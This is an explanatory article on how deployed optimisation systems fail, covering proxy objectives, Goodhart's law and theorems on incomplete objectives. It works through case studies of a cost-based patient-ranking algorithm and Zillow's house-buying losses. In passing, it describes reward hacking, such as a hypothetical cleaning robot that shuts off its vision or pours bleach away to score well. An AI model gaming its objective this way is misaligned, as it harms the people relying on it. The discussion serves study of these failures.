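# Safety failures of deployed AI optimisation systems

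## What an automated optimiser is and how it goes wrong

An automated optimiser is a computer system that chooses actions by searching for those that most increase or reduce a quantity called its objective, such as revenue, clicks, forecast cost or energy used. Landlords use such systems to set rents, trading firms to place orders, hospitals to select patients for extra care, and internet platforms to decide which advert a visitor sees. The systems may learn from data or follow formulas written by an engineer. The objective is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the operator (the firm or public body running the system) cares about.

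The stand-in is usually good enough that nobody thinks about it. Safety problems begin when the search finds an action that scores well but does harm, or when the system keeps applying old predictions after the world has changed. Either can happen while the software is working exactly as its engineers built it to.

### The decision loop

Most optimisers run the same cycle. The system observes a situation, predicts how each available action would score, chooses the best, carries it out and records the result. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes one example, a controller for cloud computers. When a machine stops responding, the controller uses the machine's hardware, operating system and failure history to choose how long to wait, from one to nine minutes, before rebooting it. It logs the total downtime as a negative reward. The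 rule it uses to choose the waiting time is called its policy. Engineers, or an automatic learning step, then use the log to improve the policy.

The log only covers the options the system chose, though. A news site that showed a reader the politics story can record whether she clicked on it, but not whether she would have clicked on the sports story she never saw. Training an image classifier is easier in this respect, because the correct label can be used to score every possible guess.

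In the simplest design, a model forecasts some quantity for each case, and a separate step ranks the cases or works out the best allocation. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a college that forecasts every applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the best prospects. A forecast is enough when the decision doesn't affect the quantity being forecast, as when someone decides whether to carry an umbrella based on the chance of rain. But Wang and colleagues studied eight consequential systems and came across no real problem of this kind. A court that sets high bail because it expects a defendant to reoffend, for instance, may make reoffending more likely.

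A bandit algorithm learns by trial and error. It usually takes the action that has produced the best results so far in similar situations, but occasionally takes a random one to test whether it works better. It treats each decision as separate.

Reinforcement learning, which also learns a policy by trial and error, handles decisions whose effects continue over time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes how Facebook used it to decide whether to send or drop a notification. Much of a notification's value arrives long after it is sent. To decide whether they needed reinforcement learning, Facebook's engineers checked whether any feature of the situation both responds to the action and helps predict the reward. If none does, a bandit is enough.

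In an auction, many parties submit bids and a fixed rule awards the prize. Thousands of online advertising auctions take place every second, too many for a person to follow, so platforms run automated bidders that spend each advertiser's budget on its behalf. The result of an auction then depends on several optimisers at once.

In the documented deployments that Rawat surveys, reinforcement learning typically controls one narrow part of an existing system, such as the settings of a bidding formula at Meta or one list of candidate videos at YouTube, and typically improves on the old method by a percent or two. Mistakes in a narrow part can still be expensive. Meta, for example, keeps half-trained bidding policies away from live auctions because slightly bad bids could lose millions of dollars within hours.

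### Three ways to fail

Much of the vocabulary for these failures comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wanted to discuss accidents in ordinary machine learning without invoking superintelligence, and they sorted five research problems by where the design had gone wrong. Negative side effects and "reward hacking" (scoring well by a route the designer never intended) come from a wrong objective. Scalable oversight is the problem of an objective that takes too many resources to check often. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can make learning go wrong even when the objective is right. Their main example was an office-cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase to save time, shut off its vision to avoid seeing mess, or use habits learned in the office on a factory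 floor, where they are dangerous.

Some notation helps distinguish the main failures. Let A be the set of actions open to the system, M(a) the objective's score for action a, and V(a) that action's value to the operator. The system picks the action in A with the highest M(a), but the operator wants the one with the highest V(a).

Reward misspecification means that M differs from the goal V the operator had in mind. It causes harm when the action with the highest M does badly on V. This harm occurs even if the system predicts M perfectly.

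Distributional shift is a fault in the forecasting. When the system makes a choice, it has only an estimate of M learned from past cases, and that estimate can be badly wrong when new cases differ from the old ones. Wang and colleagues cite the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores defendants for pre-trial detention and was built using data from 1.5 million cases in 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use the tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so its risk thresholds are badly miscalibrated there and courts detain too many people.

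A side effect is a consequence that M leaves out. Let E(a) be the harm that action a does to people other than the operator. The total value to everyone is then V(a) − E(a), and nothing in the search reduces E. If the operator cares about the harm, it belongs in V as well, and the same event is also a misspecification. If only outsiders are harmed, M may match V exactly and the operator may have no complaint.

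A small example shows how a proxy can pass every ordinary check and then fail. Suppose an app chooses how many notifications, n, to send its users each week. For every hundred users, each notification brings ten visits worth £1 each, so the proxy is M = 10n. But notifications also annoy people, and some of them delete the app. If the resulting loss is £n², the true value is V = 10n − n².

| Notifications a week | Proxy: visits | True value (£) |
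|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 |
| 3 | 30 | 21 |
| 4 | 40 | 24 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 |
| 8 | 80 | 16 |
| 12 | 120 | −24 |

If the company has only ever sent between one and four notifications, the proxy looks excellent in its records, where more visits always went with more value (a correlation of 0.98). If the system can then choose any number up to twelve, it picks twelve, which maximises the proxy, and the company loses £24 per hundred users. Five would have been best. The one warning in the old records was that each extra notification added less value than the one before (£7, then £5, then £3), but only someone already tracking the true value would have seen it. Rawat reports that Facebook's engineers dealt with the real version of this problem by building a penalty for sending notifications into the reward.

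### Goodhart's law

Economists described this pattern decades earlier. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later recast the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The best-known version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

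*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four mechanisms, listed by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, that can cause this collapse. "Regressional" Goodhart is the mildest. Height is only loosely related to skill at basketball, so a coach who drafts on height alone gets players who are less good than their height suggested. In "extremal" Goodhart, as in the notification case, the search leaves the range in which the relationship between proxy and goal held. In "causal" Goodhart, the proxy and the goal move together, but the proxy doesn't produce the goal. Amodei and colleagues imagine a designer who notices that clean offices use more bleach and so rewards a cleaning robot for using bleach, which it can do by pouring it down the drain. In "adversarial" Goodhart, other people change their behaviour to suit the measure. One proposed score for allocating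 donor kidneys ranked patients by how many years of life a transplant would add. Wang and colleagues point out that it would have weakened patients' reasons to look after their kidneys, because those whose kidneys failed younger stood a better chance of a transplant.

How much damage optimising a proxy does depends on the proxy's rare large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model in which the proxy equals the goal plus an error. Hard optimisation does little harm in this model if the errors are normally distributed. But if the errors follow a power law and have a thicker tail than the goal, higher scores go with worse outcomes among the highest-scoring options. An operator can learn very little about which case applies from the proxy's average accuracy.

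### When the objective leaves something out

The notification example had its hidden cost built in. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when an incomplete objective must end badly, and proved a result that rests on these assumptions:

- A person values L different quantities, and more of any one of them is always better.
- The quantities compete for limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each also has a floor below which it cannot fall.
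- The objective covers only some of the quantities, J of the L, and rises with each one it covers.
- Nobody revises the objective, and the system keeps improving its score as far as the limits allow.

If the process converges, every quantity that the objective omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a quantity that the objective does cover, and score higher, so the process would not yet have converged.

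Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this alone need not be a disaster, because the floor might be tolerable. Their main theorem adds the condition for real harm, which is, loosely, that pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every u, the set of feasible states worth at least u to the person is compact.) If this condition holds and the floor of an omitted quantity is low enough, optimisation eventually leaves the person below any given level of well-being. The condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

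Their example is a recommender system with four quantities: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective because those are easier to measure. We assume that none of the quantities can fall below zero and that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

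| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

For the first half of the optimisation, the proxy and the true value rise together, and anyone reviewing the project at that point would call it a success. After that, the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls. The last step has the worst trade-off, raising the proxy by one percent and cutting the true value by about twelve percent.

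The theorem's assumptions also limit where it applies. Here the floor is zero, so the damage stops at 14.14; unlimited losses would require a much lower floor. Real operators also revise their objectives. Amodei and colleagues noted that an advertising system with an obviously broken objective usually costs its owner some revenue before somebody replaces it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the guarantee of harm disappears if the system must keep the omitted quantities constant, and that frequent, well-chosen updates to the objective can produce steady gains from a system that wastes no resources.

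The strength of the optimiser also matters. A weaker system that stalled midway through the table would have served everyone better than one that reached the end. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a similar result for a far more capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes. Under their conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, the danger comes from competence, and limiting capability by the right amount yields valuable results. They also say that most known examples of reward hacking are benign. The theory gives good reason to look for harm at the extremes of a proxy, but it does not show how often deployed systems reach those extremes.

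### Costs to other people, and loops

Economists call a side effect that falls on outsiders, such as smoke from a factory, an externality. Amodei and colleagues wrote that designers who set out to avoid side effects really want to avoid externalities, since there is no need to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. *Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) expresses the idea as a formula. An ordinary system minimises a cost f(x), while theirs minimises f(x) + γE⁻(x) − δE⁺(x), where E⁻ and E⁺ are the harms and benefits to outsiders and the weights γ and δ set how much each counts.

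The algebra is easy, but it is hard to find out who the outsiders are and what they lose. In one of their examples, a company gives its staff time slots at the water cooler. This shortens the queues, but it also shortens the chance conversations that helped people work together, and measurements of waiting time would not show that loss.

In a feedback loop, the system's actions change the data that its next actions depend on. Suppose an advertising system prints popular adverts in larger type. A brief burst of clicks makes an advert bigger, which draws more clicks, so the advert may stay on top permanently. Amodei and colleagues treat this as a special case of Goodhart's law, because clicks stop measuring usefulness once the display produces them. Delayed rewards can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Agarwal and colleagues found that clickbait gains a temporary advantage because people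 click on it quickly, before slower rewards have come in.

Such loops are hard to spot from the collected data alone. If a site never shows sports stories to some group of readers, no amount of data will show that they would have preferred sports. Agarwal and colleagues therefore have the system make some choices at random and log the probability of each.

### What the technical vocabulary leaves out

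All these definitions place the fault in the objective, the data or the learning. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared that view with real incidents and found it too narrow. In one incident, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Press reports focused on the software, which had failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. But the car was a test vehicle that was expected to make mistakes, which was why it carried a human operator. The operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers had the technical means to review operators' behaviour but "rarely did so", according to the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal crash investigator, which faulted the company's "inadequate safety culture".

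Raji and Dobbe also object to engineers calling side effects "unintended". The word implies a well-meaning designer, but those who control a system can choose objectives that they know will hurt people with less power. In that case, M and V agree and outsiders bear E. An operator who is content with the objective will not repair it, so pressure has to come from elsewhere, such as a regulator, a court or the people affected.

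Their evidence is a handful of incidents, chosen because each seemed to fit one of the 2016 categories, so it cannot show how often organisations rather than algorithms are to blame. They do not want to discard the categories, and they grant that the existing terms capture a range of real problems. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common score for predictive accuracy, reaches a similar view by studying earlier technological disasters. The hazards it lists include a permanent culture of rush, compliance for show and standards that are easy to game. The last is an example of Goodhart's law applied to a company's own safety checks. Its suggestions are mostly about staff: senior people whose job is safety, traceable decisions, an honest review after every near miss, and rewards for colleagues who keep finding fault.

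## A health-care algorithm that ranked patients by cost instead of need

American hospitals run "high-risk care management" programmes for people with several serious long-term illnesses. Patients get dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment, all meant to prevent crises that would send them to the emergency room. The programmes are expensive and places are scarce, so hospitals and insurers use software to find suitable patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

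Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used products. They had its scores for patients at a large academic hospital, its inputs, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later medical records. Outsiders rarely get all of this for a commercial system. The researchers could therefore measure both the proxy (cost) and something much closer to the goal (illness), which makes the case an unusually clear example of reward misspecification. They did not name the product, but PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified it as Impact Pro, sold by the health services company Optum.

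### How the software chose patients

The software read a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. It used these data to forecast the patient's total medical spending in the coming year, and this forecast was the patient's "risk score". The hospital automatically identified everyone above the 97th percentile for the programme. If a patient was above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent background information to their primary care doctor and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them.

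Cost seemed a sensible target because sicker people generally cost more to treat, and one purpose of the programme was to save money. Health has no single agreed measure, whereas insurers have records of what they have paid. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said that with cost "you don't need to do any cleaning" of the data. Other developers, including non-profit hospitals and government agencies, had also chosen cost. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted it.

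Hospitals want to find the patients whom the programme would help most, which is a question about cause and effect. Autor (2025) explains in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* that developers turn this into a pure prediction problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The software therefore used cost as a proxy for need, and need as a proxy for benefit. The 2019 study tested only the use of cost as a proxy for need.

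### Sicker patients at the same score

The main sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015, or about 100,000 patient-years. For each score, Obermeyer and colleagues counted the chronic illnesses patients had in the year the software was predicting. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients.

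A count of illnesses doesn't measure how severe they are, so the researchers also looked at blood tests and blood pressure. At any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Earlier medical studies suggest that the gap in blood pressure alone corresponds to a 7.6% difference in death rates, and the gap in diabetes control to a 30% difference.

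The researchers then simulated removing the disparity. They compared White patients above the cut-off with Black patients below it, and where the Black patient was sicker, gave that patient the White patient's place. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That second figure measures the disparity and does not predict what better software would achieve. The simulation used illnesses that nobody could have known about in advance. It also moved places only from White patients to Black patients, although a ranking by illness would have admitted some sicker White patients from below the cut-off too.

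Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those selected, so they were already over-represented. An auditor who checked only whether Black patients got a proportionate share of places would have found nothing wrong.

### Accurate about cost, wrong about need

The software predicted costs well, as it was designed to. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Statisticians call such a score calibrated across the two groups because Black and White patients with the same score have roughly the same average cost.

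The problem arose because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less than White patients with the same specific illnesses.

An invented example shows how this leads to the wrong ranking. Suppose the health system spends $2,000 a year on each illness a White patient has and $1,600 on each illness a Black patient has. The software forecasts every patient's costs perfectly, and the hospital enrols anyone forecast to cost at least $8,000.

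| Patient | Illnesses | Spending per illness | Forecast and actual cost | Enrolled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4 | $2,000 | $8,000 | Yes |
| Black | 4 | $1,600 | $6,400 | No |
| Black | 5 | $1,600 | $8,000 | Yes |

The first two patients are equally ill, but only one gets in. A Black patient needs a fifth illness to reach the cut-off. If cost C equals k times the number of illnesses H, a patient with score R has R/k illnesses. Both groups cost exactly R at every score, so the forecast passes the calibration test, yet the group with the smaller k is sicker at every score. Better forecasting of C cannot remove this difference, because the forecasts here are already exact. Leaving out race doesn't help either, since past bills and treatments already reflect the difference in spending.

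Everyone in the real sample had insurance, so a lack of cover cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers that go with poverty, such as transport, work and child care, and to discrimination and distrust of doctors. In a trial they cite, Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned to a Black doctor than to a White one. Consistent with this account, Black patients generated lower costs for specialists and planned hospital surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

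### Changing the target

To test how much the choice of target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each model ranked at or above the 97th percentile.

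| Model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models were reasonably good at finding patients who were expensive and ill, but the share of Black patients among those ranked highest nearly doubled from the first model to the last. A developer comparing the models on general accuracy would have had little reason to think the choice between them mattered.

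The middle row also weakens the argument that a hospital trying to save money should predict total cost. Obermeyer and colleagues note that these programmes work mainly by preventing crises, while spending on primary care and home help rises. The avoidable-cost model identified more of the spending that a programme might prevent, and it also selected more Black patients.

Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use many kinds of data besides cost when they select patients. At the hospital studied, the other data made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black. That share was 19.2%, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that randomly picked the same numbers of patients from those with similar scores. It would have been 26.9% if the patients with the worst predicted health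 at each score had been picked.

The manufacturer, however, cooperated with the researchers. It repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients nationwide and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and researchers then retrained the model to predict an index that combined health with cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

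This is strong evidence that the target caused most of the disparity, but weaker evidence about patients' health, because the new target included health and the researchers measured the result by counting illnesses. They did not test whether the retrained model led to fewer hospital stays or deaths.

There is also no good public evidence that hospitals ever received the improved version. In February 2024 testimony, published in the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), Obermeyer said that he had worked unpaid with the company's engineers to rebuild the algorithm, but that it was "not totally clear" whether the company was selling the new version or the original. He believed that hospitals and insurers were still using cost-predicting algorithms, and had seen no evidence that their makers had withdrawn them. He asked Congress to stop developers from describing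 a prediction of cost as a prediction of "risk" or "needs".

Regulators had applied pressure earlier, in October 2019, when the heads of New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company. According to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, they called the results "unlawful in New York" whether or not anyone had intended them. Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* reports that they told the company to show that the algorithm was unbiased or stop using it. These were allegations at the start of an investigation, not court findings. Another vendor, Milliman (2020), tested two of its own diagnosis-based models for Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, and reported no sign of racial bias as the 2019 study defined it.

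### Need is not the same as benefit

Replacing cost with illness corrects the first assumption, but not completely, because records of diagnoses leave out illnesses that no doctor has found. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) give the example of diabetes in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*. A model trained only on whether a doctor has ever diagnosed the disease may underestimate the risk in groups that see doctors less often, so the researchers used a target that included blood tests.

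Past records can also mislead if the programme works. Patients who took part may have stayed healthier and cost less, so a model trained on their records will rate similar people as low-risk and not in need of a place. Zhang and Coston (2026) argue in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* that a model should predict a patient's expected outcome without the programme, written E[Y(0) | X], where Y(0) is that outcome and X is what the hospital knows about the patient. Training only on people who did not enrol can estimate this, provided the records capture everything that affected both enrolment and the outcome. In the 2019 study the distortion was probably small, since only 1.3% of the sample was enrolled and the researchers' checks ruled out a large effect of the programme on the study's health measures.

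Data scientists who use a language model for this work may not learn of the problem. Zhang and Coston asked eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for a care-management predictor, using synthetic data from the 2019 study. When the prompt gave no hint, none of 180 responses from the older models and three of 150 from the newer ones targeted the outcome patients would have without enrolment. In 60 of those 150, the model described the problem in its explanation but didn't fix it in the code. When the prompt explained in plain language how enrolment affects costs and how the hospital would use the predictions, 99% of the newer models' responses got it right, though the outcome they targeted was still cost.

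A perfect measure of need would still leave the second assumption untouched. Let Y(1) be a patient's outcome with the programme. If Y counts something bad, such as days in hospital, the expected benefit is E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X]. Suppose a hospital has one place and three candidates:

| Patient | Hospital days without the programme | Hospital days with it | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 19 | 1 |
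| B | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Ranking by need gives the place to A and saves one day, whereas giving it to B would save six. A might have advanced cancer that extra nursing can't slow, while B has uncontrolled but treatable diabetes.

The last column is hard to fill in because no one can observe the same patient over the same year both with and without the programme. A randomised trial would be the most reliable source. A hospital would take patients with a wide range of scores and illnesses, offer places by lottery, and follow everyone who entered the lottery. The average difference in outcomes between those offered a place and the rest would show whether the programme helps overall, and comparisons within each type of patient would show whom it helps most. Those narrower comparisons would need a much larger trial, since each uses only part of the sample.

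Without a lottery, researchers could compare patients just above the 97th percentile with those just below it. The two groups are nearly alike, except that the hospital automatically identifies only the first. This comparison would show the benefit for patients near the cut-off, but not for much healthier or much sicker patients. Ordinary enrolment records are less reliable because doctors choose patients partly for reasons the records omit.

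Recent research on what these algorithms should predict has mostly not measured how much patients benefit from enrolment. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) offers a practical way to compare total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as targets, using records from only 1,024 patients. It can help a hospital avoid the worst of the three, but none of them measures benefit. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) trains a model to predict "benefit" for 48,784 patients. But it calculates benefit from chronic conditions and avoidable expenses, so it assumes that these indicate benefit, which a trial would test. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) allows for illness and cost together, and for outcomes that researchers can observe only for some patients.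 But its care-management example defines a mistake as enrolling a healthy person or missing a very sick one, which measures need rather than benefit.

A trial would not settle what to count as a benefit, either. Coots and colleagues discuss a model for lung cancer screening that predicts how many years of life a scan would add. Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy, which researchers attribute to conditions such as income and where people live. The model may therefore predict fewer added years for a Black patient, even if the scan catches the same cancer equally early. A hospital that ranked patients by this number could again rank Black patients lower.

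## Zillow Offers: buying houses at an algorithm's price

Zillow runs the most visited property website in the United States. From 2018 to 2021, its Zillow Offers service bought houses directly from their owners, using software to help set the price, and then repaired and resold them. The care-management software had accurately forecast costs, which were the wrong target. Zillow had a better target, the price at which a house would resell, but its house-buying division still lost $422 million in one quarter.

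Executives, shareholders and economists have explained the failure differently. The housing market may have changed faster than the software could follow, owners may have accepted mainly the offers that were too high, or managers may have raised the software's prices to buy more houses. Better forecasting software would help if the market was to blame, but it would not stop managers from overriding its prices.

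### How the business worked

Zillow competed with other "iBuyers" (instant buyers), firms that make quick cash offers for houses. The first, Opendoor, launched in 2014. An owner who sells to an iBuyer doesn't have to list the house, show it to strangers or wait for a buyer.

Jeremy Jaeger, a shareholder who led a lawsuit against Zillow, described its pricing process in the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022). The process usually began with the Zestimate, an automatic estimate of current value that Zillow calculates for over 100 million American homes. Pricing analysts adjusted this figure. Other models forecast how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in that time. The result was the price at which Zillow expected to resell the house, and Zillow offered the owner that amount. If the owner was interested, Zillow sent a team to inspect the house,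 then subtracted the cost of repairs to make a final offer. The owner could complete the sale in as little as a week. Zillow then made the repairs and put the house on the market.

Zillow planned to earn its money mainly from fees and related services such as mortgages. Its finance chief, Allen Parker, told investors that the company aimed to keep the return on its houses between -2% and +2% while the business grew. On a $400,000 house, that is a gain or loss of up to $8,000. An unsold house cost Zillow about $225 a day in interest, taxes, insurance and maintenance, according to a Business Insider report that Jaeger quoted. At that rate, a 36-day delay in selling a house would cost about $8,000.

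Margins this thin made sense only if Zillow bought many houses. Rich Barton, the chief executive, set a target of 5,000 a month and told investors in 2019 that the company was "racing to scale".

### How it ended

Zillow bought 1,856 houses in the first quarter of 2021, 3,805 in the second and 9,680 in the third. It sold only 3,032 in the third quarter, according to Michigan Public's *Zillow will stop buying and renovating homes*. In mid-October it stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year, blaming a backlog of repairs. On 2 November it announced that it was closing the service and cutting about a quarter of its staff of more than 6,400.

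The best-known figure for the loss, about $304 million, is the amount by which Zillow wrote down the value of the houses on its books, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back (Zillow Group, 2021). The division's full loss for the quarter was $422 million before tax. Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on houses it had yet to take over.

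The write-down averages about $31,000 for each of the 9,680 houses. Bloomberg reported that Zillow planned to sell some 7,000 houses for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, according to the *Order* (2024) of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington in the shareholders' case. On these rough figures, Zillow had misjudged the price of a typical house by about 8%.

### A change in the housing market

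Barton blamed the forecasts, saying that the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". This is an account of distributional shift, in which the pandemic housing market behaved differently from the one on which Zillow had built its models.

There is good evidence that the models had trouble, but early in 2021 they were forecasting prices too low rather than too high. Zillow's offers were therefore too low, and many owners turned them down, so the company fell behind its target for purchases. Its return on the houses it did buy was also too high, at 5.49% before interest in the first quarter, well outside its two-point limit. By the third quarter, Zillow was paying far too much for houses.

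A fall in house prices can't explain the reversal. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) notes in a later revision that prices were rising in most places throughout 2021. Anyone who simply held houses that year should have made a profit.

But a slowdown could hurt a buyer who had already paid for future growth. Suppose a house is worth $300,000 today and the model predicts that its price will rise 6% before resale, so Zillow offers $318,000. If the price rises by only 2%, the house sells for $306,000 and Zillow loses $12,000 even though prices rose. This risk would be especially high for a company that had just corrected its models for underestimating growth. The repair backlog would have increased the risk, because each forecast had to stay accurate for longer.

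To confirm this account, an investigator would need to compare Zillow's dated forecasts for individual houses with the prices those houses later sold for. Statistical tests for drift rely on the same comparison. Zillow's announcement gave only totals, which could have come from a bad forecast or from a good one that somebody had adjusted upward.

Opendoor offers a partial comparison because it was buying houses in the same market. Buchak and colleagues report that, unlike Zillow, other iBuyers appeared to cut their purchases in late 2021. If so, firms could respond to the change in the market by buying less, and that change alone does not explain Zillow's rapid expansion. The comparison is loose because Zillow itself stopped signing contracts in October, so any difference in purchases over those months depends heavily on which weeks one counts. A proper test would compare the two firms' profits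 on similar houses bought in the same city and month.

### Owners who knew more than the buyer

Even in a steady market, a firm that makes offers to thousands of owners faces adverse selection, meaning that the owners who accept are disproportionately those who know the offer is too generous. The housing economist Bill Wheaton told NPR that "the owners know what skeletons lie in the house" and that an iBuyer does not. He compared iBuyers to health insurers, whose keenest customers are often already ill.

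The owner only needs to know roughly what the house would sell for elsewhere, not whether it has a hidden defect. Suppose many houses are each worth $300,000. The model's estimates are equally often $20,000 too high, exactly right or $20,000 too low, so Zillow offers $320,000, $300,000 or $280,000. Owners will take a small discount for a quick sale, so they accept any offer of $295,000 or more.

Two thirds of the owners accept. Zillow overpays half of them by $20,000 and pays the other half the right price, so its average overpayment is $10,000. The model is still unbiased, because its average error e over all the houses it values is zero. In symbols, E[e] = 0 but E[e | the owner accepts] = $10,000.

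Zillow's executives publicised a check of its offers that covered only houses it had failed to buy. In February 2021 Stan Humphries, its chief analytics officer, said on Bloomberg television that when owners turned Zillow down and sold in the usual way, the sale price differed from Zillow's offer by less than 1%. But Zillow could lose money only on the houses it bought. In the example, an auditor who looked only at rejected offers would find them all $20,000 too low and might advise Zillow to bid more.

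Competition makes the problem worse. When several bidders estimate the value of the same thing, the winner tends to be whoever overestimated it most, which economists call the winner's curse. Suppose a rival with an equally accurate model bids for the same houses, its errors are unrelated to Zillow's, and each owner takes the higher offer. Of the nine equally likely pairs of bids, five have a higher bid of $320,000 and three have a higher bid of $300,000. In the remaining pair, both firms bid $280,000 and the owner refuses. The average overpayment on the houses sold rises to $12,500, even though both models are as accurate as before.

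A careful buyer allows for this by bidding below its estimate. If Zillow were the only bidder and took $15,000 off every offer, it would bid $305,000, $285,000 or $265,000. The owners in the example would accept only the highest bid, so Zillow would buy a third of the houses and still overpay by $5,000 on each. The discount works much better if the owners are in a hurry and would accept $285,000. Zillow would then buy two thirds of the houses for an average of $5,000 less than they were worth.

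### What other house-buying firms did

Sales records suggest that iBuyers protected themselves in this way before 2021. Buchak and colleagues studied sales from 2013 to 2018 in Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and a suburban county near Atlanta. iBuyers paid 3.6% less than other buyers for similar houses, or about $9,000 less on an average house. They resold houses for 1.6% more than other sellers got.

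iBuyers also avoided houses that were difficult to value. The researchers used earlier sales to find which kinds of house a simple pricing formula misprices most. iBuyers bought none of the hardest quarter, and among the rest they earned least on houses that were difficult to price. Recorded features and local price trends explained over 80% of the variation in the prices of iBuyers' deals, compared with 68% for other deals. Other buyers were apparently using information that a database leaves out, such as a good view or a neglected house next door.

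The researchers built a mathematical model of a housing market to find out what limits these firms. A household that wants to move must sell its house before it can buy another. It can list the house and wait, or sell to an iBuyer in 15 days. Some houses need repairs that the owner knows about but the iBuyer can't see. The iBuyer gets an imperfect signal of each house's condition and pays the same price for all houses with the same signal. This price is too low for many owners of sound houses, who list them instead, so the houses left for the iBuyer are worse on average. The iBuyer then has to lower its price, which drives away more owners of sound houses. This cycle stops short of collapse because some owners of sound houses need to move quickly and will accept a discount.

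After fitting this model to the sales records, Buchak and colleagues changed one feature at a time.

| Change to the model | iBuyers' share of sales |
|---|---|
| No change | About 5% |
| iBuyers take 90 days to complete a purchase | Almost none |
| iBuyers' signal reveals nothing about condition | Just above 1% |
| Tenants occupy and look after the houses until resale | About 14% |
| Ordinary listed sales take only about 30 days | Almost none |

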